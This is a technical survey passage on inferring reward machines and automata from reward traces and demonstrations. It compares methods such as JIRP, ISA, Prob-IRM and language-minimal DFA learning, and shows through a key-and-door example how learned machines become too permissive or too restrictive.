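*Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf, 2022) gives a simple example. The language of all strings of 0s and 1s that end in 0 needs a DFA with two states, but a one-state Mealy machine can recognise it from the last output. The difference between the two models has led to errors in published proofs. Gold's 1978 proof that finding a smallest consistent machine is NP-hard concerns Mealy machines, and the paper shows that two later adaptations to DFAs with a two-symbol alphabet are wrong. It also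 shows that Gold's construction can produce data that a three-state Mealy machine fits but no three-state DFA does. With only two outputs, the gap is limited, because splitting each state according to the last output turns an n-state Mealy machine into a DFA with at most 2n states.

### What the rewards along the way reveal

Recording the reward at every step provides extra evidence, because a trace with n events then has a label for each of its n non-empty prefixes. Using a Mealy machine does not by itself provide this evidence, since Gold's 1978 problem gives only one output for each whole input sequence. Giantamidis and Tripakis call a recording with one final output an example, and a recording with an output at every step a trace.

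Rewards at every step help only a little when the demonstrations are clean. Given kd and kkd as successful whole traces, the smallest DFA accepts everything. The zeros in the reward traces rule out rewarding k, so the smallest reward machine rewards only d. It gives a reward on exactly the traces that the any-door machine accepts, so its precision for the lenient task on three-event traces is 57%, compared with 50% for the DFA. The zeros don't help more because they are all for k, and no demonstration contains an unrewarded d.

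A demonstration that includes a failed attempt is more useful. In the lenient task, someone who tries the door before fetching the key produces dkd → (0, 0, 1). The event d earns both 0 and 1 in this recording, so no one-state machine fits it. If the recording were labelled only "success", the DFA that accepts everything would fit it. Trimming recordings down to the steps that worked would remove the failed attempt, which the learner needs to see to infer the second state.

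If an event has earned r different rewards, the machine needs at least r states, because each state can give only one reward for that event. In the deterministic version of Corazza and colleagues' mining task, reaching the market can earn 0, 1 or 1.1, so the machine needs at least three states. The difference between 1 and 1.1 also prevents the state after gold from being merged with the state after platinum.

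Finding the smallest machine is hard even when every prefix is labelled. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, show how to convert a run of a machine with two outputs into a DFA sample that labels every non-empty prefix, and back. They prove that deciding whether a DFA, Moore machine or Mealy machine with at most m states fits the data is NP-complete, even when the data consist of a single run with two input symbols and two outputs. For data from several runs, they show that Pitt and Warmuth's result still holds, so even finding a machine close to the smallest size is intractable unless P = NP.

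Reward machines, like DFAs, can therefore be learned by slow exact search or by fast merging, and Xu and colleagues offer both. Their proof that the agent eventually finds the best policy assumes a smallest machine and does not cover RPNI-RM, their merging method. In their experiments, the policies learned with RPNI-RM usually still converged to the best ones.

### Errors in both directions

Until the agent first succeeds, every reward in its data may be 0. In that case, the smallest machine that fits the data has one state and outputs 0 at every step. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, no machine is stricter. A DFA learner given only successes makes the opposite mistake and produces a DFA that accepts everything.

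The period in which every reward is zero can be long. In the mining task, every episode without a successful delivery produces only zeros. In Xu and colleagues' driving task, a car gets a reward of 1 after about 100 time steps if it has reached its destination and obeyed the right-of-way rules. Two comparison methods that did not learn a reward machine were still getting almost no reward after as many as two million training steps. Demonstrations avoid this problem because each contains a success, but they also cause the one-state key-and-door machine to give too much reward.

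Penalties can spread in the same way. Suppose that x means deleting a file and p means getting the owner's permission. Deleting without permission earns a reward of −1, and deleting with permission earns 0. If the recordings are x → (−1) and p → (0), the smallest machine has one state and penalizes every deletion, including those the owner has approved. If the only recording is px → (0, 0), the smallest machine also has one state, but it penalizes no deletions. The true rule is the same in both cases, so the direction of the error depends on which outcome was recorded.

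Given both x → (−1) and px → (0, 0), the learner needs two states, and the machine penalizes x only before permission. The data still don't determine whether permission covers one deletion or all later ones. That depends on which state x leads to after permission, and both versions need two states.

Published tasks also use penalties. In Harvest, another task from Corazza and colleagues, the agent earns rewards for planting, watering, harvesting and selling in that order, and is penalized for breaking the sequence. Parac and colleagues assume a reward of −1 whenever an episode ends in a dead end, and their machine then enters a rejecting state that it never leaves. If such a machine also penalizes a legitimate action, it cuts off every reward that could have followed.

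Minimising states doesn't favour either kind of error, because whether a machine with a given number of states fits the data depends on which rewards are equal and which differ, not on their size or sign. If we swap 0 and 1 throughout the data, or change every reward r to −r, the same machines fit once we change their outputs in the same way. This extends the complement symmetry of DFAs to any set of rewards.

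However, reward machines leave the learner more gaps to fill than DFAs, because a transition missing from the data needs a reward as well as a destination. Suppose the data are kd → (0, 1) and d → (0), without the second demonstration. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, sixteen two-state machines fit, and half of them reward the agent for taking the key a second time. In Corazza and colleagues' constraint problem, the reward for an event in a given state is a variable that may take any real value if the event never occurs in that state in the recordings, so a sensible default, such as 0, has to come from outside the data.

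### After the first reward

If episodes end at the first reward, no recording shows what happens next. The three machines that remained in the strict task all pay nothing on traces that begin with d. They differ only in where the rewarded d leads:

- If it leads to the dead state, the machine pays once.
- If it leads to the start state, the machine pays again each time the agent takes the key and opens the door.
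- If it leads back to the state after k, the machine pays for every further d.

All three machines have three states, so size is no reason to prefer the one that gives a single reward. The choice makes no difference to the agent while every episode ends at the first reward. But someone might later use the machine in an environment where episodes continue. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from the first opening onwards is worth ten times a single reward, so the agent would learn to keep opening the door indefinitely.

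Recordings that continue past the first reward can settle this, and they also change how many extra states the constraint requires. Suppose a recording is kdkd → (0, 1, 0, 0). Taking the key and opening the door again after a success gives no reward, so even the lenient machine needs a third state, "done". The strict machine also has three states, because an early d can lead to "done" as well. Completed and hopeless tasks can share a state because neither can produce any further reward. A DFA needs separate states for them, because it must accept one and reject the other.

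When recordings stop at the first reward, a reward machine needs three states instead of two to enforce "no door before the key". When recordings continue past it, the rule adds no states. Suppose the data omit dkd but include d → (0) and enough longer recordings to show that no reward follows a success. Exactly three machines of the smallest size then fit the data. In one, an early d changes nothing; in another, it rules out any later reward; and in the third, it counts as taking the key. Minimising the number of states therefore no longer favours the lenient version over the strict one.

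Xu and colleagues describe a class of reward machines that limits repeated rewards. Some states are final, and a transition gives a reward of 1 only if it enters a final state from a different state. A final state can't lie on a cycle, apart from a loop to itself, so a machine with one final state gives a reward at most once. But success is again tied to a state, and "done" can't double as the dead state because entering it gives a reward of 1, so the constraint again requires an extra state. For the three sets of recordings in the table, the smallest machines in this class have two, three and four states, the same as the DFAs.

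### Noisy rewards

The merge test described so far requires rewards to match exactly. With noisy rewards, the same trace kd might receive 0.97 in one episode and 1.02 in another, and then no ordinary reward machine fits. If the different values fall on different traces, a machine may fit, but only with extra states. Take kd → (0, 0.97) and kkd → (0, 0, 1.02). The smallest machine now has two states and switches between them on every k, which tracks whether the number of k's is odd or even. It still gives a reward of 1.02 for d alone, so the state added by the noise does not enforce the constraint.

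Corazza and colleagues observed this growth on the noisy mining task, where Xu and colleagues' method inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. One remedy is to replay each surprising episode and average its rewards. With twenty replays per episode, this worked on the mining task but was slower than Corazza and colleagues' method. On Harvest, it got stuck waiting for even five replays, because the agent rarely encounters the same sequence twice.

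In the paper's own method, each transition has an average reward, and a recorded reward fits if it lies within a fixed tolerance of that average. The tolerance is the same for every transition and large enough for the noisiest reward in the task. Two histories can therefore share a state if one average lies within the tolerance of both histories' rewards.

If the tolerance is too wide, the learned machine can miss a constraint. Suppose some other reward in the key-and-door environment is so noisy that the tolerance has to be 0.5. A one-state machine that outputs 0.5 for every d then fits all the recordings in the table, since 0 and 1 are both within the tolerance. It gives failed attempts too much reward and real successes too little. Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any two reward distributions covered by a single interval of the permitted width have the same average.

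Parac and colleagues deal with noise in the events instead of the rewards. In their example, a sensor that is right 99% of the time detects coffee. Only two of the 108 squares contain a coffee machine, so when the sensor fires, the probability that there is coffee is 65%. They sample several possible versions of each recording, and their learner need not fit them all. They warn that the learner may discard valid but rare behaviour because it can look like noise.

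Rule violations are often rare too, which can matter in a merge test that Von Berg and Aichernig sketch for mislabelled data. The test counts the outputs in the merged states that differ from the most common output for the same state and event. It rejects the merge if that many mismatches would be improbable at the assumed error rate. The final machine keeps only the most common output. With an assumed error rate of 1% and a threshold of 5%, the method recovered the correct model of a car alarm from 200 recordings of a faulty one. The rare observations in that case were faults, so ignoring them was correct.

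With the same settings, the statistical test can lose the rule that the door needs the key. Suppose the data contain a hundred copies of kd → (0, 1) and a few of d → (0), and the learner considers merging the start state with the state after k. The exact test rejects this merge after one failed attempt at the door without the key. The statistical test rejects it only after six, and with fewer failures the merged machine rewards d without the key. The opposite error is also possible. After a hundred failed attempts without the key, the statistical test treats up to three successes with the key as noise, and the merged machine never rewards opening the door.

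## Does an agent's own experience correct a machine that is too permissive?

In the examples so far, the learner received a fixed set of recordings. An agent that trains on a learned machine keeps producing new ones, and any of them may contradict the machine. JIRP, an algorithm by Xu and colleagues, uses these contradictions to correct the machine.

### The JIRP loop

JIRP alternates between training the agent and relearning the machine:

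1. The agent runs an episode, using the current machine to track its progress.
2. JIRP compares the rewards the agent received with the rewards the machine gives for the same events.
3. If the two sequences differ anywhere, JIRP stores the episode as a counterexample.
4. It then finds a smallest machine consistent with all the stored counterexamples, resets the agent's action values and starts again.

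The agent keeps one table of action values for each machine state, and every step updates all of them. The table for the current machine state uses the reward the environment gave. The other tables use the reward the machine predicts for the same event in their states, so the agent can act on a wrong prediction about a state it has never been in.

In the lenient key-and-door task, d earns a reward of 1 if k came earlier. We assume here that episodes end at the first reward. The door is three steps from the start, or eight if the agent fetches the key first. Traces omit the steps where nothing happens.

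JIRP can start from any machine, such as one that never gives a reward. The agent wanders until it happens to take the key and open the door. This episode, kd → (0, 1), contradicts the machine. The smallest machine that fits the episode has one state and rewards every d.

With one machine state, the agent has one table, which doesn't record whether it has the key. After a few successes, the table gives the door a high value. The agent then goes straight to the door without the key and gets no reward. It tries again, because each failure lowers the value only by a fraction. These repeated attempts produce the episode ddd → (0, 0, 0), which contradicts the permissive machine.

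The next machine needs two states. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, eight two-state machines fit both episodes, and four of them wrongly reward a second k. Suppose JIRP picks one of these four. Each time the agent takes the key, JIRP also updates the table for "has key" as if the agent had taken it a second time and earned the predicted reward. So once the agent has the key, it tries to take it again and gets no reward, which refutes this machine too.

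Four machines remain. They differ in what a second k does and in where d leads after a success, which no longer matters because the episode is over. In two of them, the second k correctly changes nothing. In the other two, it leads back to the start state, as if the agent had put the key back, so these machines wrongly predict no reward for kkd.

This last error is much harder to find. The best route is to take the key once and open the door, and all four machines give the same result for it. If the agent takes the key twice by accident, it goes back for the key when it is using one of the incorrect machines. A third k then brings the machine back into line with the task, so the success that follows doesn't reveal the error. The error shows up only if the agent takes the key twice and then walks to the door, even though its table favors going back for the key. Suppose the agent has five actions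 to choose from, picks one at random 10% of the time, and needs five steps to get from the key to the door. Once its tables have settled, the probability of this sequence is about 0.02⁶, or six in a hundred billion.

### The convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP almost surely converges to an optimal policy in the limit, which means with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows without bound. The theorem applies to a finite environment whose rewards some reward machine describes exactly, and it has three further conditions:

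- Each new machine is a smallest one that fits the counterexamples.
- The agent explores, so that every available action always has a positive probability.
- Episodes last at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine.

The proof first shows that the relearning must stop. Each new machine must fit every stored counterexample, including the one that ruled out the previous machine, so no rejected machine is learned again. The true machine fits all the counterexamples, so a smallest machine never has more states than the true one. If there are finitely many possible rewards, only finitely many machines are within that limit.

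The last machine must be right about every trace that can occur. If it were wrong about one, it would also be wrong about a trace short enough to fit into an episode. Exploration would eventually produce that shorter trace and trigger relearning, so this machine would not be the last.

For the office grid, which has 108 cells, and a three-state machine, the formula requires episodes of about 2.6 × 10³³ steps. A more direct argument shows that |M| · |A|² steps are enough, which is 108 × 3² = 972 for the office. On the shortest path to a disagreement, the combination of environment state, true machine state and learned machine state never repeats, because any loop could be cut out to make the path shorter. Xu and colleagues used office episodes of 1,000 steps.

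A preference for few states thus makes the first machine too permissive, but it also guarantees that the corrections end. Any other limit that leaves finitely many candidates would also guarantee this. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that their method, ISA, relearns the automaton only a finite number of times if the target automaton is in its search space, and the proof uses only the fact that the space is finite.

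In the experiments, JIRP relearned only at fixed intervals and used RPNI-RM, the merging method that the theorem doesn't cover. In the driving task, it relearned at most once every 100 episodes of 100 steps each. The agent reached the best policy within 100,000 steps, so it needed no more than about ten machines. In the office task, the agent took 150,000 steps, while the two comparison methods had reached only 60% of the best average reward after 200,000. In a crafting game on a 21 × 21 grid, it took 400,000 steps, and the comparison methods were at 50% after 600,000.

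### False promises and missed rewards

The key-and-door run shows that an agent generally discovers a falsely predicted reward more readily than a reward the machine fails to predict. Training steers the agent toward a falsely predicted reward if it looks better than the alternatives, and the agent then finds that it isn't there. When the machine wrongly predicts no reward, training steers the agent elsewhere, so only exploration can reveal the mistake. Some false predictions of reward also go untested because the agent already has a better route, but they don't affect its behaviour while that remains the case.

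An agent quickly discovers a penalty that its machine has left out, because nothing deters it from the penalised action. But it avoids actions that the machine wrongly penalises, and so misses the evidence that the machine is wrong. In the file-deletion example, an agent whose machine penalises every deletion has no reason to try deleting a file with the owner's permission.

An agent's own experience is therefore best at correcting permissive errors. However, the agent learns that an action is forbidden by taking it and losing the reward. This does little harm in a simulator but is not always acceptable outside one.

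ISA's experiments give some idea of how often each kind of error is found. ISA labels each trace as a goal trace, a dead-end trace (a failure that the agent cannot undo) or an incomplete trace. The automaton must accept goal traces, reject dead-end traces and do neither with incomplete ones. ISA checks this after every step, and as soon as the automaton gets a trace wrong, ISA ends the episode and relearns the automaton. For example, an automaton that accepts any d moves to its accepting state when the agent tries the door without the key. The task isn't over, so ISA stores d as an incomplete trace.

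In tasks without dead ends, ISA leaves out the rejecting state. Every incomplete trace that it stores is then a case in which the automaton accepted too early, and every goal trace is a success that the automaton missed. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report how many of each ISA needed, on average over up to 20 runs:

| Task | Missed successes | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Get wood, then go to the toolshed | 1.4 | 3.0 |
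| Get iron and wood in either order, then go to the factory and the bridge | 2.2 | 28.5 |
| Touch a red ball and then a green one, and a blue one at any time | 15.4 | 33.0 |
| Touch red, green, blue and cyan balls in that order | 11.7 | 49.6 |

One missed success in each run is the first success, because ISA doesn't start learning until it occurs. False acceptances outnumber missed successes in all four tasks, by about thirteen to one in the second. The third task has a higher share of missed successes, probably because there are more ways to complete it. These counts include only the errors that the agents found, so they are consistent both with small automata usually being too permissive and with agents rarely discovering the opposite error.

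### When no contradiction arrives

JIRP needs the true reward for every episode. Suppose someone learns a machine in one setting and then uses it to supply the rewards in another, where nobody measures success independently. If the machine rewards every d, the agent is rewarded for going straight to the door without the key. This error was easy to expose during the JIRP loop, but now it persists, because the machine produces the rewards and no episode can contradict it.

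A constraint can also be missing from the reward. Suppose trying the door before taking the key damages the lock, but the environment still gives a reward of 1 for dkd. The lenient machine is then the true one in the theorem's sense, so JIRP converges to it and more training doesn't correct it. Likewise, if the reward in the driving task depended only on arrival, the correct reward machine would contain no traffic rules.

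Other errors survive because the sequence of events that would expose them cannot occur in the training environment. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that JIRP is guaranteed only to find one of the machines that differ solely on such impossible sequences. In a typical driving run, the final machine differed from the one the designers had drawn, although both gave the same rewards on every sequence that could occur on that map. The two might give different rewards on a map with a different layout.

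Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show an office in which the agent cannot reach the desk without passing the coffee machine. Every trace that reaches the desk therefore includes coffee first, so the smallest automaton requires only reaching the desk. They attribute this to learning from "positive examples only", meaning traces that the environment can produce, including failures. The omission is harmless in this office, but in one with a second corridor that bypasses the coffee machine, the automaton would accept a delivery without coffee.

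To address this, they trained the agent on 50 random grids for the office tasks and 100 for the crafting tasks, running one episode in each grid in turn. They say that one hand-picked grid for each route to success would be enough in tasks without dead ends. A random set of grids may not include the informative layout.

A different learner, LRM, avoids the problem by looking for a machine that predicts the next event well rather than the smallest one. In the single-corridor office, the desk can be the next event only after coffee, so remembering the coffee improves the prediction.

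Parac and colleagues describe the same failure and suggest a more direct fix, based on a method by Hasanbeig and colleagues. The learner lists traces up to some length that the candidate machine accepts but the environment cannot produce, and treats them as negative examples. In the single-corridor office, this would restore the coffee requirement, but it would also add rules that reflect only the floor plan. If a wall forces the agent to collect the mail before the coffee, the learner would conclude that the task requires that order. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the maximum length is also difficult.

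Finally, a learner that has only demonstrations cannot run tests. A machine that rewards every d is consistent with kd, kkd and every other demonstration that stops at its first d. By Gold's theorem, no number of further successful demonstrations would be enough, in general, to identify the correct machine.

### What an expert's actions reveal

Demonstrations show both the events and what the expert did between them. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses the expert's actions to learn a machine without seeing any rewards. The learner knows how the environment works and how likely the expert is to choose each action, given the expert's location and the events so far.

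The method relies on a short lemma. The expert's choice depends only on the environment state and the machine state, so if the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. They give all the pairs to a solver, which searches for the smallest machine that assigns different states to the two histories in each pair. One pair is enough to rule out the one-state machine. The method then searches for rewards that would make the expert's behaviour optimal.

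In the key-and-door task, an expert standing between the key and the door walks towards the key until it has it, and then towards the door. The empty history and k therefore need different states, even if nobody has recorded a failed attempt at the door.

The expert's actions can also distinguish the strict task from the lenient one. The theory assumes an expert that receives a small bonus for varying its actions, so it does everything occasionally, including trying the door too early. In the strict task, no reward is possible after that, so only the bonus is left and the expert chooses its actions uniformly at random. It behaves differently before any event, after k and after d, so these three histories need three states. In the lenient task, the expert still goes to fetch the key after an early d, so d needs no state of its own.

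This evidence depends on the assumptions about the expert. A person who always takes the key first never shows what they would do after an early d. With a limited number of demonstrations, the measured action frequencies will also differ by chance, and a learner that treated every difference as real would add unnecessary states. Shehab and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much data the method needs.

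The method also cannot recover rules that make no difference to the expert's behaviour in the environment. If the only path to the door leads past the key and the agent picks the key up automatically, the expert takes the same path whether or not the key is required. The paper therefore claims only that the learned machine is "policy-equivalent" to the true one, meaning it would produce the same expert behaviour in that environment.

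A follow-up paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), removes the list of events as well. The learner sees only which states the expert passes through and how the expert acts, and must work out which states count as "key" or "door". A negative example is now a pair of state trajectories after which the expert acts differently in the same state.

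The paper proves that a machine that satisfies the constraints from all trajectories of up to |S| · u² steps also satisfies those from any longer trajectories, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. For a grid of 16 cells and at most four machine states, the limit is 256 steps.

There are far too many possible trajectories of that length to collect them all, so the active version of the method queries the expert for extensions of particular trajectories, a little at a time. These queries could in principle cover histories that demonstrators avoid, such as trying the door early, but only if the expert can say what it would do next.

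### Corrections with unreliable sensors

JIRP and ISA relearn after a single contradiction, which makes sense only if the recorded events are correct. Parac and colleagues designed Prob-IRM for noisy sensors, where a surprising episode may be a sensor error. It keeps a probability for each machine state. At the end of an episode, it calculates an error, −ln p, where p is the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome (success, dead end or neither). It relearns when the average error since the last relearning exceeds a threshold (0.6 in the experiments), and it adopts the new machine only if it scores better on the stored examples.

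Prob-IRM can therefore keep a machine that wrongly predicts success, even after an episode clearly contradicts it. Suppose the machine was 99% certain that the agent had succeeded, and the episode shows that it had not. The error is about 4.6. If the machine predicted the other nine episodes perfectly, the average error is 0.46, which is below the threshold, so Prob-IRM does not relearn the machine. If the agent keeps returning to the unrewarded door, the average will soon exceed the threshold, but it may stay below if the agent commits a violation only occasionally.

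Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks, each on five sets of ten random maps, with one or two sensors that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. At 100% and 90%, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent that had the correct machine from the start, though it took longer to reach that level. At 80%, it did worse than that agent on the hardest task, visiting four places in order. ISA, which treats every sensor reading as correct, failed to converge on that task when there was any noise.

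Prob-IRM also loses the guarantee that relearning will stop. It may leave an example unexplained if fitting it would make the machine too complicated, so it can return to a machine it has discarded. In a constructed case where reaching either A or B counts as success, it alternates forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. But the switches quickly become rare, and by the hundredth relearning, the next switch takes about 500 million new traces.

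A more practical problem is that the agent's data narrows as its policy improves, perhaps down to goal traces along one path. To keep Prob-IRM from treating the rarer traces as noise, Parac and colleagues use the current machine to generate extra examples. Prob-IRM lists every path through the machine to its accepting or rejecting state, takes all the subsequences of each path, and labels each subsequence by where it ends in the machine. Each generated example has a quarter of the weight of a recorded one. These examples made learning considerably faster on the task of touching four coloured balls in order, with sensors that were right 80% of the time.

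The generated traces preserve what the machine already contains, including its mistakes. A machine that rewards every d will generate the trace d and label it a success. The agent's real failures at the door then have to outweigh these generated successes before Prob-IRM corrects the error.

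## What happens when permissiveness is penalised alongside size?

A learner that has only demonstrations cannot try the door without the key, but it can prefer machines that accept fewer traces. Adding this preference also tests whether having few states is enough to make a machine permissive. If it were, choosing carefully among machines with few states would not help.

### Minimal language within a bound

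Avellaneda and Petrenko (2019), in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, combine a preference for small automata with a preference for less permissive ones. Given a set P of successes and a number n, the learner considers the DFAs that have at most n states and accept all of P. It returns a language-minimal one, meaning that no other DFA in this group has a language that is a proper subset of its language.

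Neither preference is useful alone. Minimising only the number of states gives the one-state machine again, and minimising only the language gives a machine that accepts exactly P, because every consistent machine accepts at least P. When the number of states is bounded, a machine that accepts exactly P may exceed the bound, and the learner then has to choose one that accepts more than P. Avellaneda and Petrenko say that the bound sets the degree of approximation.

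A limit on the number of states can leave several language-minimal machines. In *Fixing the State Budget*, Gange, Ganty and Stuckey give an example in which the only success is ab and the machine may have at most two states, with missing transitions counting as rejection. Three languages are then minimal, and none contains another: a followed by any number of b's, any number of a's followed by b, and ab repeated any number of times.

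### Searching for smaller languages

Avellaneda and Petrenko's method starts with a DFA that fits the successes. If another DFA within the bound accepts less, the method adds an artificial failure to rule out the current one, and repeats. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues present a more direct search in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. It starts from the one-state machine that accepts everything. In each round, a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold) looks for a DFA with at most n states that meets three conditions:

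- It accepts every demonstration.
- It rejects everything that the current machine rejects.
- It rejects at least one trace that the current machine accepts.

The solver encodes the second condition by tracking which pairs of states, one from each machine, the same trace can reach. If the current machine's state in such a pair rejects, the new machine's state must reject too. For the third condition, the solver must find a trace of at most n² events on which the machines differ. If no DFA meets these conditions, the current machine is language-minimal and the search ends.

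For kd and kkd with n = 2, the search might go from the machine that accepts everything to the any-door machine, then to "ends in d", and then to "ends in an odd number of d's", where it stops. It might also jump straight to "contains a k" and stop there. The complete two-state DFAs have four minimal languages:

| Machine accepts | A wrong acceptance | Traces of up to two events accepted, out of 7 | Three-event traces accepted, out of 8 |
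|---|---|---|---|
| traces that end in an odd number of d's | d | 2 | 3 |
| traces with an odd number of d's | d | 3 | 4 |
| traces with a k | k | 4 | 7 |
| any number of blocks, each one event, then any number of k's, then d | dd | 3 | 2 |

None of these four languages contains another. The first machine accepts dkd but not dk, and the second does the reverse. Only the third accepts k. Only the fourth accepts the empty trace, and it rejects both d and k. Every other two-state machine that fits accepts everything that one of these four accepts, and more.

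So two states are too few for this task, whichever two-state machine the learner chooses. But the choice still matters, because one language-minimal machine may accept two of the eight three-event traces and another may accept seven.

Roy and colleagues tested their search on 28 samples of 1,000 successes each, drawn from random DFAs with two to ten states. It needed on average 14% as many rounds as Avellaneda and Petrenko's method, but each round took longer, so the two methods took about the same total time.

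They also learned formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, again minimising what the formula permits within a size limit. They generated 10,000 successes from each of twelve known formulas, one of which is essentially the key rule: if a₁ happens, a₀ doesn't happen before it. Their main method learned a formula at least as strict as the true one in only five of the twelve cases. In the other seven, the learned formula permitted something the true one forbids.

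Those seven errors don't show that minimising the language fails. The method compared formulas only on traces of up to eight events, so it could stop before reaching a minimal one. At least two of the true formulas were also too long for the size limit of ten.

### Counting accepted traces

Bordais and Neider count the traces of up to 2n − 2 events that a DFA accepts, instead of comparing languages. They look for a DFA within the bound that has the lowest count, and such a DFA is always language-minimal.

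The proof uses the fact that two DFAs with n₁ and n₂ states that accept different languages must differ on some trace of at most n₁ + n₂ − 2 events. Suppose that A has the lowest count but another DFA within the bound, A′, accepts a proper subset of L(A). Then A accepts some trace of at most 2n − 2 events that A′ rejects. A′ accepts no trace that A rejects, so A′ has a lower count than A, which contradicts the assumption.

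The length limit comes from sorting the states of both machines together. The sorting starts with two groups, accepting and rejecting, and each round splits any group whose members can be told apart by one more event. Each round that changes anything adds at least one group, and there can be at most n₁ + n₂ groups, so the sorting ends within n₁ + n₂ − 2 rounds. Gange and colleagues earlier proved a similar lemma, with a limit one event longer, for replacing a large known automaton with a small one that accepts at least as much.

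A language-minimal machine need not have the lowest count. All four machines in the table are language-minimal, but only the first has the lowest count for n = 2. On three-event traces, the fourth machine accepts fewer than the first, so the ranking depends on which traces are counted. The ranking also changes in an example from Gange and colleagues. Counting traces of up to three events favours the language of repetitions of ab, which contains only the empty trace and ab at those lengths. They also tried weighting traces by probability, with each event and the end of the trace equally likely at every step. The empty trace then has a weight of one third, and this weighting favours the other two languages.

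Finding the lowest count is hard. Bordais and Neider prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some DFA with at most n states accepts all of P and no more than a given number of traces up to the length limit. Checking a proposed DFA is easy, even though the count can be exponentially large, because one can compute how many traces of each length reach each state, working up from length 0.

Their hardness proof uses the limit on accepted traces much as other learners use failures. Suppose the learner may accept at most c traces outside P, and P contains c + 1 continuations of one history but none of the same continuations of another. If the two histories shared a state, the machine would accept at least c + 1 traces outside P. The learner therefore has to keep them apart, even without a recorded failure.

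The result also implies that a learner could find the lowest count by binary search, using a number of SAT solver calls that is polynomial in n. With three events and n = 8, about 24 calls would be enough. The best known limit on the number of rounds in Roy and colleagues' search is exponential in n, but in practice the search needed at most about 20.

In Bordais and Neider's tests on the same 28 samples, the theoretical advantage didn't help. Their method, which used an integer programming solver instead of binary search, was far slower than Roy and colleagues' method. They got better results from a cruder use of counting, which gave Roy and colleagues' search a different starting point from the usual one-state machine. To build the starting machine, they generated random transitions, made only the states where demonstrations end accepting, and changed one transition at a time as long as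 the count fell. On the ten hardest samples, the search itself was much faster in five cases, and the whole process was significantly faster in three of those. The other five showed no improvement.

Both papers measured speed on these samples, not precision or recall. For the effect on permissiveness, the key-and-door task has to serve.

### From one state to five

The table shows which complete DFA has the lowest count for the demonstrations kd and kkd as the bound rises:

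| Bound n | Machine accepts | Traces of up to 2n − 2 events accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | traces that end in an odd number of d's | 2 of 7 |
| 3 | any number of k's, possibly none, then d | 4 of 31 |
| 4 | one or more k's, then d | 5 of 127 |
| 5 | kd and kkd | 2 of 511 |

A three-state machine can include a dead state. The three-state machine with the lowest count still accepts d alone, but two other language-minimal machines reject every trace that begins with d. One accepts zero or more repetitions of "one or more k's, then d". The other accepts every trace that begins with k. Both enforce "no door before the key" without any examples of failure, although the first also accepts doing nothing as a success and the second accepts taking the key alone.

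With four states, the learner can avoid those mistakes too. To check that "one or more k's, then d" is language-minimal, consider any four-state machine that accepts both demonstrations and nothing outside this language. It needs a dead state, because no continuation of d is acceptable, and an accepting state for kd. The start state and the state after k must both be rejecting and must differ from the dead state. They also differ from each other, because d is rejected from the start state but accepted after k. That uses all four states. The state after kk must be rejecting and lead to acceptance on d, so it is the state after k. The machine therefore accepts any number of further k's before the d, and its language is no smaller.

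Other machines are also language-minimal at n = 4. One accepts any sequence of kd's and kkd's, including the empty sequence. Another accepts k, then either event, then any number of d's, so it counts kk as a success.

At n = 5, the only minimal language consists of the two demonstrations. A complete DFA for it needs separate states for the start, k, kk, success and failure (the dead state). Raising the bound further doesn't change the result. If missing transitions meant rejection, the dead state wouldn't count toward the size, and each of the last three rows of the table would need one fewer state.

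No value of n gives the key-and-door machine. At n = 3, where it would fit, another three-state machine accepts a proper subset of its language by also requiring the trace to end in d. From n = 4, "one or more k's, then d" is also smaller than the key-and-door language, and smaller even than the strict version of the task, which allows anything after the first k as long as a d follows. Penalising permissiveness therefore makes the learned machine too restrictive. On three-event traces, the four-state machine has 100% precision but only 25% recall against the lenient task, because it accepts kkd and rejects kdk, kdd and dkd.

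More demonstrations would correct this if the bound is right. The key-and-door machine accepts sixteen traces of up to four events. Given all sixteen as demonstrations and n = 3, counting returns the correct machine. Any other language within the bound must differ from it on a trace of at most four events, and since every candidate accepts the sixteen, it can differ only by accepting an additional trace. The learner needs no failures, but somebody has to demonstrate traces such as ddkd, in which the door stays shut twice before anyone fetches the key. With n = 4, the same argument would require all successes of up to six events.

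The result now depends on the bound n on the number of states, as it previously depended on minimising that number. Every DFA allowed at n is also allowed at n + 1, so each language that is minimal at n contains one that is minimal at n + 1. In this sense, fewer states mean a more permissive machine. But this holds only when the learner already chooses the smallest languages each bound allows, and nothing in kd and kkd indicates which bound to use.

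### When the learner forbids too much

The opposite error also occurs, in a different form, in research on robot safety. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) study inverse constraint learning, in which the learner knows a task's reward and infers a hidden constraint from an expert's behaviour. The constraint should forbid highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but didn't.

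The reward adds information that event traces lack. Suppose kicking the door open earns the full reward but breaks a house rule. An expert who instead makes the longer trip for the key accepts a smaller discounted reward, which is good evidence of a rule. Reaching for the key at most twice loses the expert no reward, so that pattern is much weaker evidence of one.

Even so, Kim and colleagues say that earlier methods often learn constraints that forbid everything the expert did not do. Learners commonly train a policy with some randomness, which gives it a small chance of reaching every reachable state. The constraint that best separates this policy from the expert then forbids every state the expert didn't visit. This constraint fits the original task but is likely to interfere with a new one. They also describe a concurrent method by Lindner and colleagues that treats all unseen behaviour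 as unsafe. That method doesn't need to know the reward, but the robot can only combine trajectories that the expert has demonstrated.

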